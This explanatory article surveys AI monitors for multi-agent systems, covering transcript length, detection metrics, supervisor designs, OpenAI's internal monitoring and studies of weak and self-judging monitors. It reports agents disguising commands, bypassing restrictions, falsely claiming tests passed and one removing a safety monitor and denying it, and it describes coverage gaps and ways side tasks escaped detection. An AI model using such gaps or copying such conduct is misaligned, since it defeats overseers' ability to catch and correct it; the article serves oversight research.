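# AI Monitors for Multi-Agent Systems and Their Reliability on Long Transcripts

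## What monitors read and how they are judged

An AI monitor is a language model that reads what other language models have done and flags anything that looks wrong. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now work as agents as well as answering questions. An agent pursues a goal over many steps. At each step it might open a file, search the web or run code, and it uses the result to choose the next step. Several agents that share a task, exchange messages or affect each other's work form a multi-agent system. Monitors are needed because a busy multi-agent system produces far more text than its owners can read.

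Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe language-model monitors as now common, alongside older security and network monitoring. They work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, and start from the premise that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A companion post, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), defines it more narrowly as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. The wider definition is more useful here because it also covers ordinary errors, such as mistakes in arithmetic. Taylor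 and colleagues tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on, under either definition, were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### A short transcript

A monitor reads a transcript, which is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and their results. The transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, if the developer keeps that reasoning. Papers also call a transcript a trace, trajectory or log. Its length is measured in tokens, the units in which a language model reads text. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

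In an invented example, an online shop applies discount codes twice, and its owner asks three agents (a planner, a coder and a tester) to fix the error.

| Entry | Agent | What the record holds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | The owner's request, with an instruction to leave the tests unchanged; a plan to find the fault, correct it and run the tests | 300 |
| 2 | Coder | A call that opens the checkout file; the whole file as the result | 6,000 |
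| 3 | Coder | A rewritten function; a message that the fault is gone | 800 |
| 4 | Tester | A call that runs the tests; a log with 212 passes and one failure, for orders without a discount | 9,000 |
| 5 | Tester | A message to the planner that all tests pass | 100 |
| 6 | Planner | A message to the owner that the work is finished | 100 |

The coder's change broke ordinary orders, the tester missed the only line of the log that showed the failure, and the owner received a false report. More than nine tenths of the 16,300 tokens come from the log and a file, neither written by an agent.

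### How transcripts grow

Real tasks take more steps than this, and each step adds its own file, web page or log. *Interlock* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long tasks, measured 32,370 completed runs. The average record held 84,292 tokens, with about 28 agent turns and 42 tool calls, or about 2,000 tokens per call. One record in twenty exceeded 171,000 tokens. Research agents produce longer records. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of 1,170 records of agents developing scientific ideas, 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens and the longest reaches 255,865. (These counts include the formatting around the messages; without it, 30% of the records would fit within 64,000.) *Classifier Context Rot*, by Martin and Roger, reports that coding sessions often exceed 500,000 tokens, whereas the test sets researchers had built for monitors rarely exceeded 100,000.

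Some reported token counts are much larger because they count the same text many times. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of agents on software jobs that last for hours, reports totals from millions to hundreds of millions of tokens per run. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it resends the earlier record at every step, and the total counts that text each time. For example, a transcript that grows by 2,000 tokens at each of 42 steps ends at 84,000 tokens, but the model has by then received 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 42), or about 1.8 million. The models wrote roughly 0.5% of the tokens in *SWE-Marathon*, and most of the rest was resent text. A monitor that reads the finished transcript once processes only the shorter length, though the transcript itself can still be repetitive. One agent in the same test made the identical tool call 877 times in a row.

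A person reading 250 words a minute would need about four hours to read the average *Interlock* record and 25 hours to read a coding session of 500,000 tokens. Reading all 32,370 *Interlock* runs would take one person around 68 working years.

A language model can fit such a record in its context window, the most tokens it can receive at once. In March 2026, that window reached a million tokens for two widely used Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to the software developer Simon Willison. But a model that can receive a million tokens may not read them as reliably as it reads ten thousand.

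### What a monitor looks for

AISI's primer lists three things that monitoring can detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The shop's transcript contains an honest mistake, because the tester reported no failures although the log showed one. If the coder had instead disliked the checkout page's layout, spent forty steps restyling it and never returned to the discount, the run would have drifted from its task, even if each step was competent. It would have been a knowing breach if the coder had remembered the owner's instruction to leave the tests unchanged, but still deleted the failing test and reported a clean run.

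A knowing breach and a mistake differ only in the agent's reasons, so a monitor that sees only actions often cannot tell them apart. A coding agent that was told to keep a test would delete it in the same way whether it had ignored the instruction or forgotten it. The chain of thought may show which happened, if the developer has kept it and it reflects what the model was doing. Taylor and colleagues describe monitors that read actions, chain of thought or both, while *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that covertly pursue their own goals, removes the reasoning and has the monitors judge only what an outsider could observe.

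MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems that researchers at UC Berkeley drew up in 2025, gives some idea of how often each problem occurs. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it is based on more than 1,600 transcripts from seven software frameworks and distinguishes 14 types of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 9.1% of failures to agents that wrongly passed faulty work, as the tester did, 8.2% to missing or incomplete checks, and 7.4% to drift from the task. Another 11.8% involved disregard of the task's explicit instructions, but this figure doesn't separate agents that overlooked an instruction from agents that read it and went ahead. The systems studied date from 2025 or earlier, and the shares may well have changed since.

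Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts dangerous actions by four causes: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, instructions that an outsider has planted in a file or web page, and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Its check on agents' actions blocks the action in all four cases, so the cause matters mainly afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to correct a line of code or stop using the model.

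All of this matters more in longer runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that persistence, which lets a model solve hard problems, also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI had given a few of its staff a model trained for long tasks, and paused access after seeing kinds of failure that its tests before release had missed. AISI (2026) reported a more serious case from its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, in which models took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test but caused no real-world harm.

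### During the run or after it

Online monitoring checks agents while they work, when someone can still prevent harm. A monitor that can also block an action or halt an agent is a supervisor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a classifier checks every tool call before it runs and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

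Anthropic tested manual approval of commands with 1,053 paid participants, who knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* reports that they caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted in their sessions, while the classifier caught 89%. This shows that a human check on every step can be weak. The test covered only single commands at the moment of approval, so it doesn't show how well people or the classifier would do with a long record.

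*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies apply offline monitoring to the agents they use in-house. Offline monitors read transcripts of actions the agents have already finished and flag some for human reviewers, who judge them and decide what to do. Any damage has happened by then, so GovAI wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection.

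The delay gives an offline monitor more evidence. An online check on the coder's rewritten function (entry 3) would probably let it through, because the code looks plausible and there was no proof it was faulty until the tests ran. An offline monitor can read the function and the test log together.

### Verdicts, scores and error rates

A monitor can answer with a verdict or a suspicion score. The prompt in *Classifier Context Rot*, which resembles one that Anthropic uses for offline monitoring, lists the kinds of harmful behaviour to look for, supplies the transcript and requires the reply to begin with a verdict of true or false. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* has the monitor give a suspicion score, a whole number from 1 to 10. The developer then picks a threshold and flags every transcript that reaches it.

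Scores are easier to adjust than yes-or-no verdicts because the developer can move the threshold without changing the monitor. With verdicts, the balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on the prompt, and Martin and Roger had to reword theirs slightly for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* also found that scores did significantly better than yes-or-no answers when false alarms had to be rare. The paper assigned a 5 to any transcript for which the monitor refused to answer or gave no valid score, so a threshold of 5 would flag all of these transcripts and a threshold of 6 would flag none.

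Suppose a monitor scores ten transcripts, five with a real problem and five harmless. The bad ones receive 10, 9, 8, 5 and 3, and the harmless ones receive 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1. Recall is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. All three depend on the score threshold for flagging.

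| Flag scores of | Bad ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Recall | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 or more | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 or more | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve", written AUROC in some papers) to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if five bad transcripts score 10, 9, 8, 5 and 3, pairing each with each of five harmless ones gives 25 pairs. In this example, the bad transcripts scoring 10, 9 and 8 each outscore all five harmless ones, which gives 15 pairs. The one scoring 5 outscores three and the one scoring 3 outscores two, so the bad transcript scores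 higher in 20 of the 25 pairs and the AUC is 0.8.

A single number like this can leave out what a developer most needs to know. Imagine another monitor that gives the bad transcripts 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the harmless ones 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every bad transcript outscores four of the five harmless ones, so the AUC is again 0.8. But a harmless transcript got the highest score, so this monitor can't catch any bad transcript without also raising a false alarm, whereas the first monitor catches three with none. If the developer can accept one false alarm, the new monitor is better, because it catches all five and the first still catches only three. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* objects to the ordinary AUC because that measure counts performance at false-positive rates so high that reviewers couldn't keep up with the alarms. The problem is worse in real workloads than in this example,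 where half the transcripts are bad. Bad transcripts are rare in practice, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### What a monitor can lose in a long record

These measures apply to transcripts of any length, but a monitor that does well on 16,000 tokens may do worse on 500,000. One way it can fail is by overlooking something in the transcript, such as a line that reports a failed test or a command that deletes a file. This is an example of what researchers call context rot, the decline in a model's reliability as its input grows.

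A monitor can also fail to apply goals and rules stated much earlier in the transcript. The shop owner's instruction to leave the tests unchanged appears once, in the first entry. If the coder deletes a test 300,000 tokens later, a monitor may detect the deletion but not identify it as a violation, because it no longer connects the deletion with the instruction.

A monitor can also detect that a run failed without being able to identify where the error occurred. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step failure attribution. In the shop's run, the error began with the coder's function in entry 3 and reached the owner because of the tester's report in entry 5. The planner's closing message contains the false claim, but a monitor that attributes the failure to the planner would lead the owner to repair the wrong agent.

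## How one model supervises many agents

The problems a monitor can catch in a group of agents depend on which parts of the record it reads. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for agents to report their state, counts the possible links between pairs of agents: 15 among 6 agents, 190 among 20 and 1,225 among 50. A developer has to choose which of these conversations the monitor reads, and whether it also reads the work each agent does between messages.

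Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by what it sees, how often it checks and how it scores. Scoring made a large difference on runs in which an outsider had planted an instruction in a tool's result. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation had 0.52, barely better than guessing. Each of those runs had a single agent, so one record held everything. In a group, each agent has its own record, and a fault can be visible only when the records are read together.

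### Code that nobody tested

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks a new team of three agents to change how the checkout calculates tax, and tells all three that the code must pass its tests before release.

| Agent | What its transcript shows | What it tells the others on the shared channel |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | It opened the checkout file and rewrote the tax function | The change is ready, and a teammate has run the tests |
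| Reviewer | It read the new function and compared it with the tax rules | The code looks right, and a teammate has run the tests |
| Release agent | It read both messages and published the code | The change is live, and a teammate ran the tests first |

None of the three transcripts contains a call that runs the tests. Each agent assumed that someone else was responsible for testing and reported that assumption as fact.

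### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can review one message or action at a time, perhaps with a short description of the task. It returns a score, or a decision to allow or block the item, and can do so before the action takes effect. But such a monitor can't check a claim against what other agents did. In the shop's run, it would probably let everything through, because all three messages are plausible and publishing code is the release agent's normal work.

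A monitor on one agent's whole transcript receives everything that the agent wrote, did and was sent, and returns a verdict or score for that agent. It could catch a coder that deleted a test early in the run and denied it later. If the coder never ran the tests, that is no fault as long as a teammate did, but the monitor can't check this from the coder's transcript alone. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the same gap, in which one agent checks a condition, another relies on it, and a failed check can spread unnoticed. Giving each agent its own monitor would not close the gap, because each of the three monitors would still see only one transcript and find no fault with its own agent.

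A monitor on the shared channel reads the messages agents send one another and flags conversations that look wrong. It can detect agents that contradict or wait for each other, but it can't see the work that the messages describe. Here the channel contains three reports that agree, and a team that had actually run its tests could have posted the same ones.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) measured how much such public messages reveal. Han built small teams that combined reports into a decision, then deliberately broke one of each team's rules for handling information. In one run, the team's software counted two copies of the same news story as independent reports. A language model identified 26% of the broken rules from the teams' public outputs and 63% from their internal records. In 43 of 72 runs where a team broke its rules for accepting or weighing evidence, the final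 answer was still right, so a developer who examined only failed runs would have missed those faults.

A monitor across all transcripts receives every agent's record and returns a verdict on the whole run. It can search the shop's three transcripts for a test run, find none, and compare that with the three claims. Ordinary software could do this search if someone thought to program it, but a language model may notice that the claims need checking without being specifically told. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that a message can lose part of its content on the way and still be readable, so it also helps that a joint record holds each message both as sent and as received.

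Even this monitor can't detect what isn't in the logs. If another server ran the shop's tests automatically, the lack of a test call in the agents' transcripts wouldn't prove that the tests hadn't run. Han therefore allows a third verdict, "unknown", for cases where the records fit both a violation and a correct run. With an ordinary prompt, the language model's verdicts were often more certain than the records supported. Prompts that spelled out what counted as evidence mostly prevented this.

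Reading everything also makes the input long. Nine records of the average length in *Interlock* would total about 760,000 tokens, which raises the price and the risk of context rot. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a compromise from manufacturing, where engineers place a few sensors so they can tell from the readings which machine went wrong. The method learns from normal runs how variation passes from one stage to the next, then picks the few outputs that would best separate the possible sources of a fault. Most systems check at fixed places or at every step, and no benchmark yet tests where monitors should go.

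### Monitors that step in

Researchers have built several supervisors that combine these positions. For an early one, described in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (February 2025), Barbi, Yoran and Geva trained a small statistical classifier to predict failure from how uncertain an agent was when it chose an action. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to its possible next words, so the classifier did not read the text itself. If it predicted failure, the software restarted the conversation.

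This raised success rates by up to 17.4 percentage points in a detective game and 20 points in a game about sharing a fishery. The fishery result comes from only 20 games and has wide margins of error. Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 of the alarms and found no identifiable fault in about a quarter. The method is now mainly of historical interest. It can't identify what went wrong, and it would miss an agent that is confidently mistaken, like the agents at the shop.

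#### SupervisorAgent

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, introduced SupervisorAgent in October 2025. It uses a language model, but calling one after every step would cost too much, so ordinary code looks at each step first. The code calls the supervisor in four cases:

- an agent has finished a sub-task and submitted its report;
- a tool or program has returned an error;
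- an agent may be wasting effort;
- a result is longer than 3,000 characters.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the code flagged possible wasted effort when an agent made the same tool call five times in a row. It also triggered a routine check every eighth step.

The supervisor receives the overall task, the agent's sub-task and recent actions, and a summary of the latest step. To judge wasted effort, it also receives a record of all the agents' actions. It can then approve the step, add a hint, replace the result with a corrected or shorter version, or ask another agent to verify a fact. It can give at most two hints per sub-task, which prevents an endless loop of corrections.

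In one GAIA run, an agent was paging through a company's blog to find a story from December 2022. The supervisor told it to search for the date instead, and the agent found the story. The supervisor then cut the agent's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438. Without supervision, the same system gave up on the question.

Across GAIA, supervision reduced token use by 29.68%, from about 528,000 tokens per question to 371,000, including the supervisor's own tokens. Accuracy stayed at 50.91%, but each question took 37% longer. Compressing long results accounted for much of the reduction and almost all of the delay. When Lin and colleagues switched off error correction or hints, accuracy fell by two or three points, a difference of only a few questions.

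Compression can also lose information. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that when a single result exceeds 200,000 characters, as happened in the OAgents framework, the supervisor may omit important details or invent some. The agent then sees only the shortened version. In the shop's earlier run, the supervisor would have compressed the 9,000-token test log, and might have highlighted the one failed test or removed it.

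SupervisorAgent would probably miss the untested tax code, because that run produced no error or loop and the supervisor's job with a finished report is to condense it.

#### QuadSentinel

*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) checks every message and action against written rules. Before the agents start, a language model translates the developer's policy into statements that can be true or false, and into rules that combine them. For example, a ban on publishing sensitive information becomes a rule that "this information is sensitive" and "this action publishes content" must never both be true.

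Four components then handle each message or action:

1. A state tracker selects the statements that seem relevant and decides whether each is true. The rest keep their earlier values.
2. A threat watcher updates a risk score for each agent, based on its recent behaviour.
3. A policy verifier applies the rules and lists any violations.
4. A referee allows or blocks the message or action. A small model rules first, and a larger one reviews any decision to block.

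A blocked agent receives the reason, so it can remove a password from a message, for instance, and try again.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and harmless tasks. It caught 85.2% of the harmful ones, with a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Without the second ruling, it caught every harmful task but also blocked 34.1% of the harmless ones. Supervision almost doubled the number of tokens and made runs a third longer. The test was small, so one or two more false alarms would have changed the false-positive rate noticeably.

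QuadSentinel can detect only violations of rules registered in advance. It could catch the untested tax code if the shop's policy required a test run before release, because it follows every agent's actions and would find no test run. But the state tracker would have to check those actions for a test run rather than rely on an agent's claim that one had happened.

#### AgentForesight

Some errors break no rule and produce no error message, such as a plausible but wrong fact that later agents build on. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) trained a monitor to catch such errors. After every step, the monitor reads the run so far, including all the agents' turns, and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names a step and an agent. It looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have allowed the run to succeed. It must do this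 without seeing the rest of the run or knowing whether the run will fail, whereas a monitor that looks for the error after a failure has both kinds of information.

The training data came from about 2,300 runs on mathematics, coding and general research tasks. The researchers produced some of the failures by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the agents continue. For natural failures, they used agreement among several language-model judges to identify the decisive step.

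The monitor, a small model with seven billion parameters, was trained in two stages. It first learned from pairs of records that differed by one step. The right answer was to continue when the record stopped just before the error, and to raise an alarm when the record included it. In the second stage, the monitor was rewarded for naming the right agent and for placing the alarm close to the right step.

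On runs held back from training, AgentForesight identified the exact step in 59.5% of failures, compared with 54.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger general models tested. The difference in false alarms was much greater. AgentForesight interrupted 2.4% of the good runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro interrupted 43.2%. On a score that combines missed errors with wrongly placed alarms, AgentForesight reached 66.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 46.6.

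False alarms matter especially in this design because the monitor can raise one at every step. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt about 33% of good 40-step runs (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

The held-back runs came from the same process as the training runs, which gave AgentForesight an advantage over models without that training. It also did better than GPT-4.1 on Who&When, a separate collection of failed runs, where it found the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. The untested tax code would still be difficult for it, because the fault is that no agent tested the code, and that omission has no obvious step.

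### Who acts on a warning

A multi-agent system can detect a problem and still fail to fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. Problems were detected in a third of the runs but never effectively repaired.

One reason may be that agents in a team leave problems to each other. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams behaved less ethically than single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues then looked for the cause by asking Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed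 to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

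Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every agent's transcript to find out what had happened inside the teams. The model recorded whether each agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether the agent had passed the problem to a teammate or argued that it needed no fix. The model had to support each positive answer with a quotation.

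Mythos Preview teams tested less often than single agents, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident expects someone else to help. Across all five models in the study, differences in testing, finding harm and fixing it statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap.

That figure doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them without controlling them. The model that read the transcripts also knew the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its answers. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

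Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organising the team. The table gives the gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models. For sepsis, safety is the share of cases the program caught, and for the recommender, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
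| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out requirements for the whole program, before dividing the work. Using the safety lead and the safety document together was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the recommender gap.

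Review by separate agents, fellow coders or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap either. At the shop, a rule that everyone must make sure the tests have run might therefore achieve little. It would be better to give one agent the job of running the tests and the power to stop the release. An outside monitor would still need to read that agent's transcript, because the agent could also make mistakes.

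## Whether the monitor must be stronger than the agents

Developers usually give their hardest work to the best model they have, so a monitor stronger than the agents often doesn't exist. They then have to choose between a copy of the same model and something weaker.

How much the monitor's strength matters depends on why it would miss a problem. At the online shop, where three agents released tax code that nobody had tested, a weak monitor might be unable to compare the transcripts and see that none contains a test run. Another monitor might notice this but not call it a fault, because it assumes the coder probably had a reason for what it wrote. If the tests run on a separate server that leaves no record, the transcripts can't show whether the code was tested. A stronger model should be better at comparing transcripts, but it can't supply a missing record. Tests are needed to find out whether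 it is less inclined to excuse an agent.

### OpenAI's monitor in March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, was monitoring 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It reviewed each session after it finished, reading everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chain of thought. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The traffic it didn't cover came mainly from unusual or local setups.

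The monitor flagged agents that had disguised commands, called other copies of themselves to get around a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated loop had sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time, and the agent began to reply with its own instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI attributed these replies mostly to extreme confusion, while some outside readers saw a real attempt to stop the loop.

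OpenAI had found no sabotage, no scheming (the covert pursuit of an agent's own goals) and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The monitor had also caught every problem that employees reported independently, as well as others they had not reported. Catching everything employees reported is weak evidence of high recall, because employees notice only some of what goes wrong, and nobody can count the cases that both they and the monitor missed.

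METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July 2026 to examine the monitoring system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that the exercise covered the system as it stood on and before that date, and that one of its main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the estimates that between 75% and 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and 99.2% of internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex figure was close to the one from March.

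However, some eligible traffic did not reach the monitor. The monitor skipped compaction events, in which an agent condenses its earlier record because its context window is full. From May to July this left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unread, so the monitor probably read about 89% of all Codex traffic in those months (0.992 × 0.9). OpenAI's staff had already noticed the gap, and they closed it during the review. When the review began, the monitor also didn't cover training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A stronger monitor would have missed the same text because it would never have received it.

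OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with more parts. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The layers above are, in order, a model that reviews the traffic, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and a human response. The agents' record has also changed. Constantin reports that an OpenAI agent running GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

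### Copies that judge copies

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn point out that developers often build monitors from their own models. They want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test six claims about monitoring. The first three are that monitors cover all internal use, would detect a rogue agent, and deserve trust.

When OpenAI published its system in March, readers first asked whether the latest model could be trusted to supervise itself. If it ever formed a plan, the copy acting as monitor might share the plan and not report it. OpenAI's staff accepted the concern and agreed that collusion needs to be measured. They still thought the strongest model was the best main monitor for now, partly because most of the misconduct they had found came from a fixation on completing the task, or on seeming to. A monitor has a different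 task from the agent it reads, so that fixation gives it no obvious reason to be lenient. They added that several monitors, including older models, read every session.

Extra monitors help only if they catch bad sessions that the others miss. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad sessions. If their misses are independent, only 4% of bad sessions escape both, but if they miss the same sessions, 20% still do. Models from one developer may well share blind spots. A smaller model is not necessarily independent either, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which could pass on the larger models' faults.

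Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured a kind of leniency that models can show without a secret plan. They had ten models judge actions such as code changes and emails. Sometimes the user presented the action in a new conversation, and sometimes it was in the model's own earlier reply and a follow-up question asked for a rating. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own reply.

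When models rated their own code in a new conversation, their ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in a follow-up turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. In another test, this bias toward its own work made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted by the researchers. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

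Where the action appeared mattered much more than what the monitor was told about its author. When Khullar and colleagues told a model in a new conversation that it had written the code itself, its average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. A developer can avoid most of the problem by giving the monitor the transcript as a document in a new conversation. This doesn't help an agent that reviews its own work at the end of a session. Ordinary tests can also miss the weakness, because a monitor that did worse on its own code still scored 0.99 in both arrangements when another model had written the code.

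All ten models are now old (the newest was GPT-5), and they judged short, simple tasks. None was known to be pursuing a hidden goal, so the study can't settle whether a scheming model would protect its copies.

### Strong and weak monitors compared

In January 2026, METR directly tested how much a monitor's strength matters by pairing agents with monitors of different abilities. Each agent received a main task, such as finding a vote count on Wikipedia, and a side task that it had to complete without arousing suspicion, such as installing a particular program. The monitor saw the main task and the transcript but not the instructions for the side task. It estimated the probability that the agent was doing something other than the main task. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only the main task.

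METR ranked the models by time horizon, the task length, in human working time, beyond which a model usually fails. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer time horizons completed more of them unnoticed. When the monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, the ratio between the two time horizons predicted fairly well how often an agent would go unnoticed. If that pattern holds, a monitor that is good enough for today's agents will become less reliable as the agents improve.

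Monitors also caught more side tasks when they could read the agent's reasoning. With GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting as the agent, the average catch rate rose from 52% to 80%. (METR originally published a much wider gap and corrected it in July 2026.) With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because the monitors received summaries of its reasoning instead of the full text.

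These figures come from six main tasks and nine side tasks, and only about six harmless runs set each threshold. METR also counted a transcript as harmless if it was too long for the monitor's context window, which happened in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of that model's failures therefore reflect a small window rather than poor judgement. The agents had no special training in concealment and often behaved very suspiciously. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and developers have since replaced all of them with stronger ones, so the direction of the results is more useful than the catch rates.

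### Why the monitors missed things

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, treats detection as depending on both how much the agent's output reveals and how much the monitor can extract from it. The study gives the example of an agent that reports faithfully in French to a monitor that can't read French. The report contains all the information, and a better monitor would find it.

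Some of the failures in METR's study were of this kind. In one run, an agent stopped working on a machine-learning exercise to solve an unrelated probability puzzle. The monitor, GPT-4o, assigned zero probability to misconduct and wrote that the agent had kept to its plan.

METR also often found that a monitor had noticed the relevant action and then explained it away. GPT-4o saw another agent download and run a program that searches a computer for security weaknesses. The agent's main task was to get a small language model to reveal a secret, and GPT-4o concluded that the program might be part of that task. Stronger monitors also did this. GPT-5 read a run in which the agent wrote an irrelevant phrase into its notes, checked that it was there and added it again. GPT-5 called the notes harmless record-keeping and gave the run a score of 0.03, well below the threshold of 0.12. METR thought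 a person would probably have been suspicious.

A more capable monitor may still excuse suspicious behavior, because it has already read the evidence and must decide how much benefit of the doubt to give. A stricter prompt would make the monitor excuse less but could also produce more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests 22 models as monitors, scores misses and false alarms separately. A model may also refuse to give a verdict.

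Most of GPT-5's misses as a monitor came from runs in which the agent could do nearly all of the side task in its reasoning, which the monitor didn't see, and then write down a number or a few words. METR doubted that it was fair to expect even a very capable monitor to catch these.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can still lack the evidence it needs. Guan and colleagues gave agents impossible tasks, for example by making every tool call fail, and checked whether the agents admitted it. Monitors missed more dishonest answers here than in the study's other tests of misconduct. Some of the misses seemed unavoidable, because falsely claiming to have finished takes so little thought that the chain of thought may hold no trace of it. The shop's tester could have written its report of a clean test run with just as little thought, so the test log would be much better evidence than the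 tester's reasoning.

### Help for a weaker monitor

A developer that distrusts copies of its best model may prefer a weaker monitor and try to compensate for its weakness. Guan and colleagues tried giving a weak monitor more time to think. They scored each monitor by multiplying its recall, the share of bad cases it catches, by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

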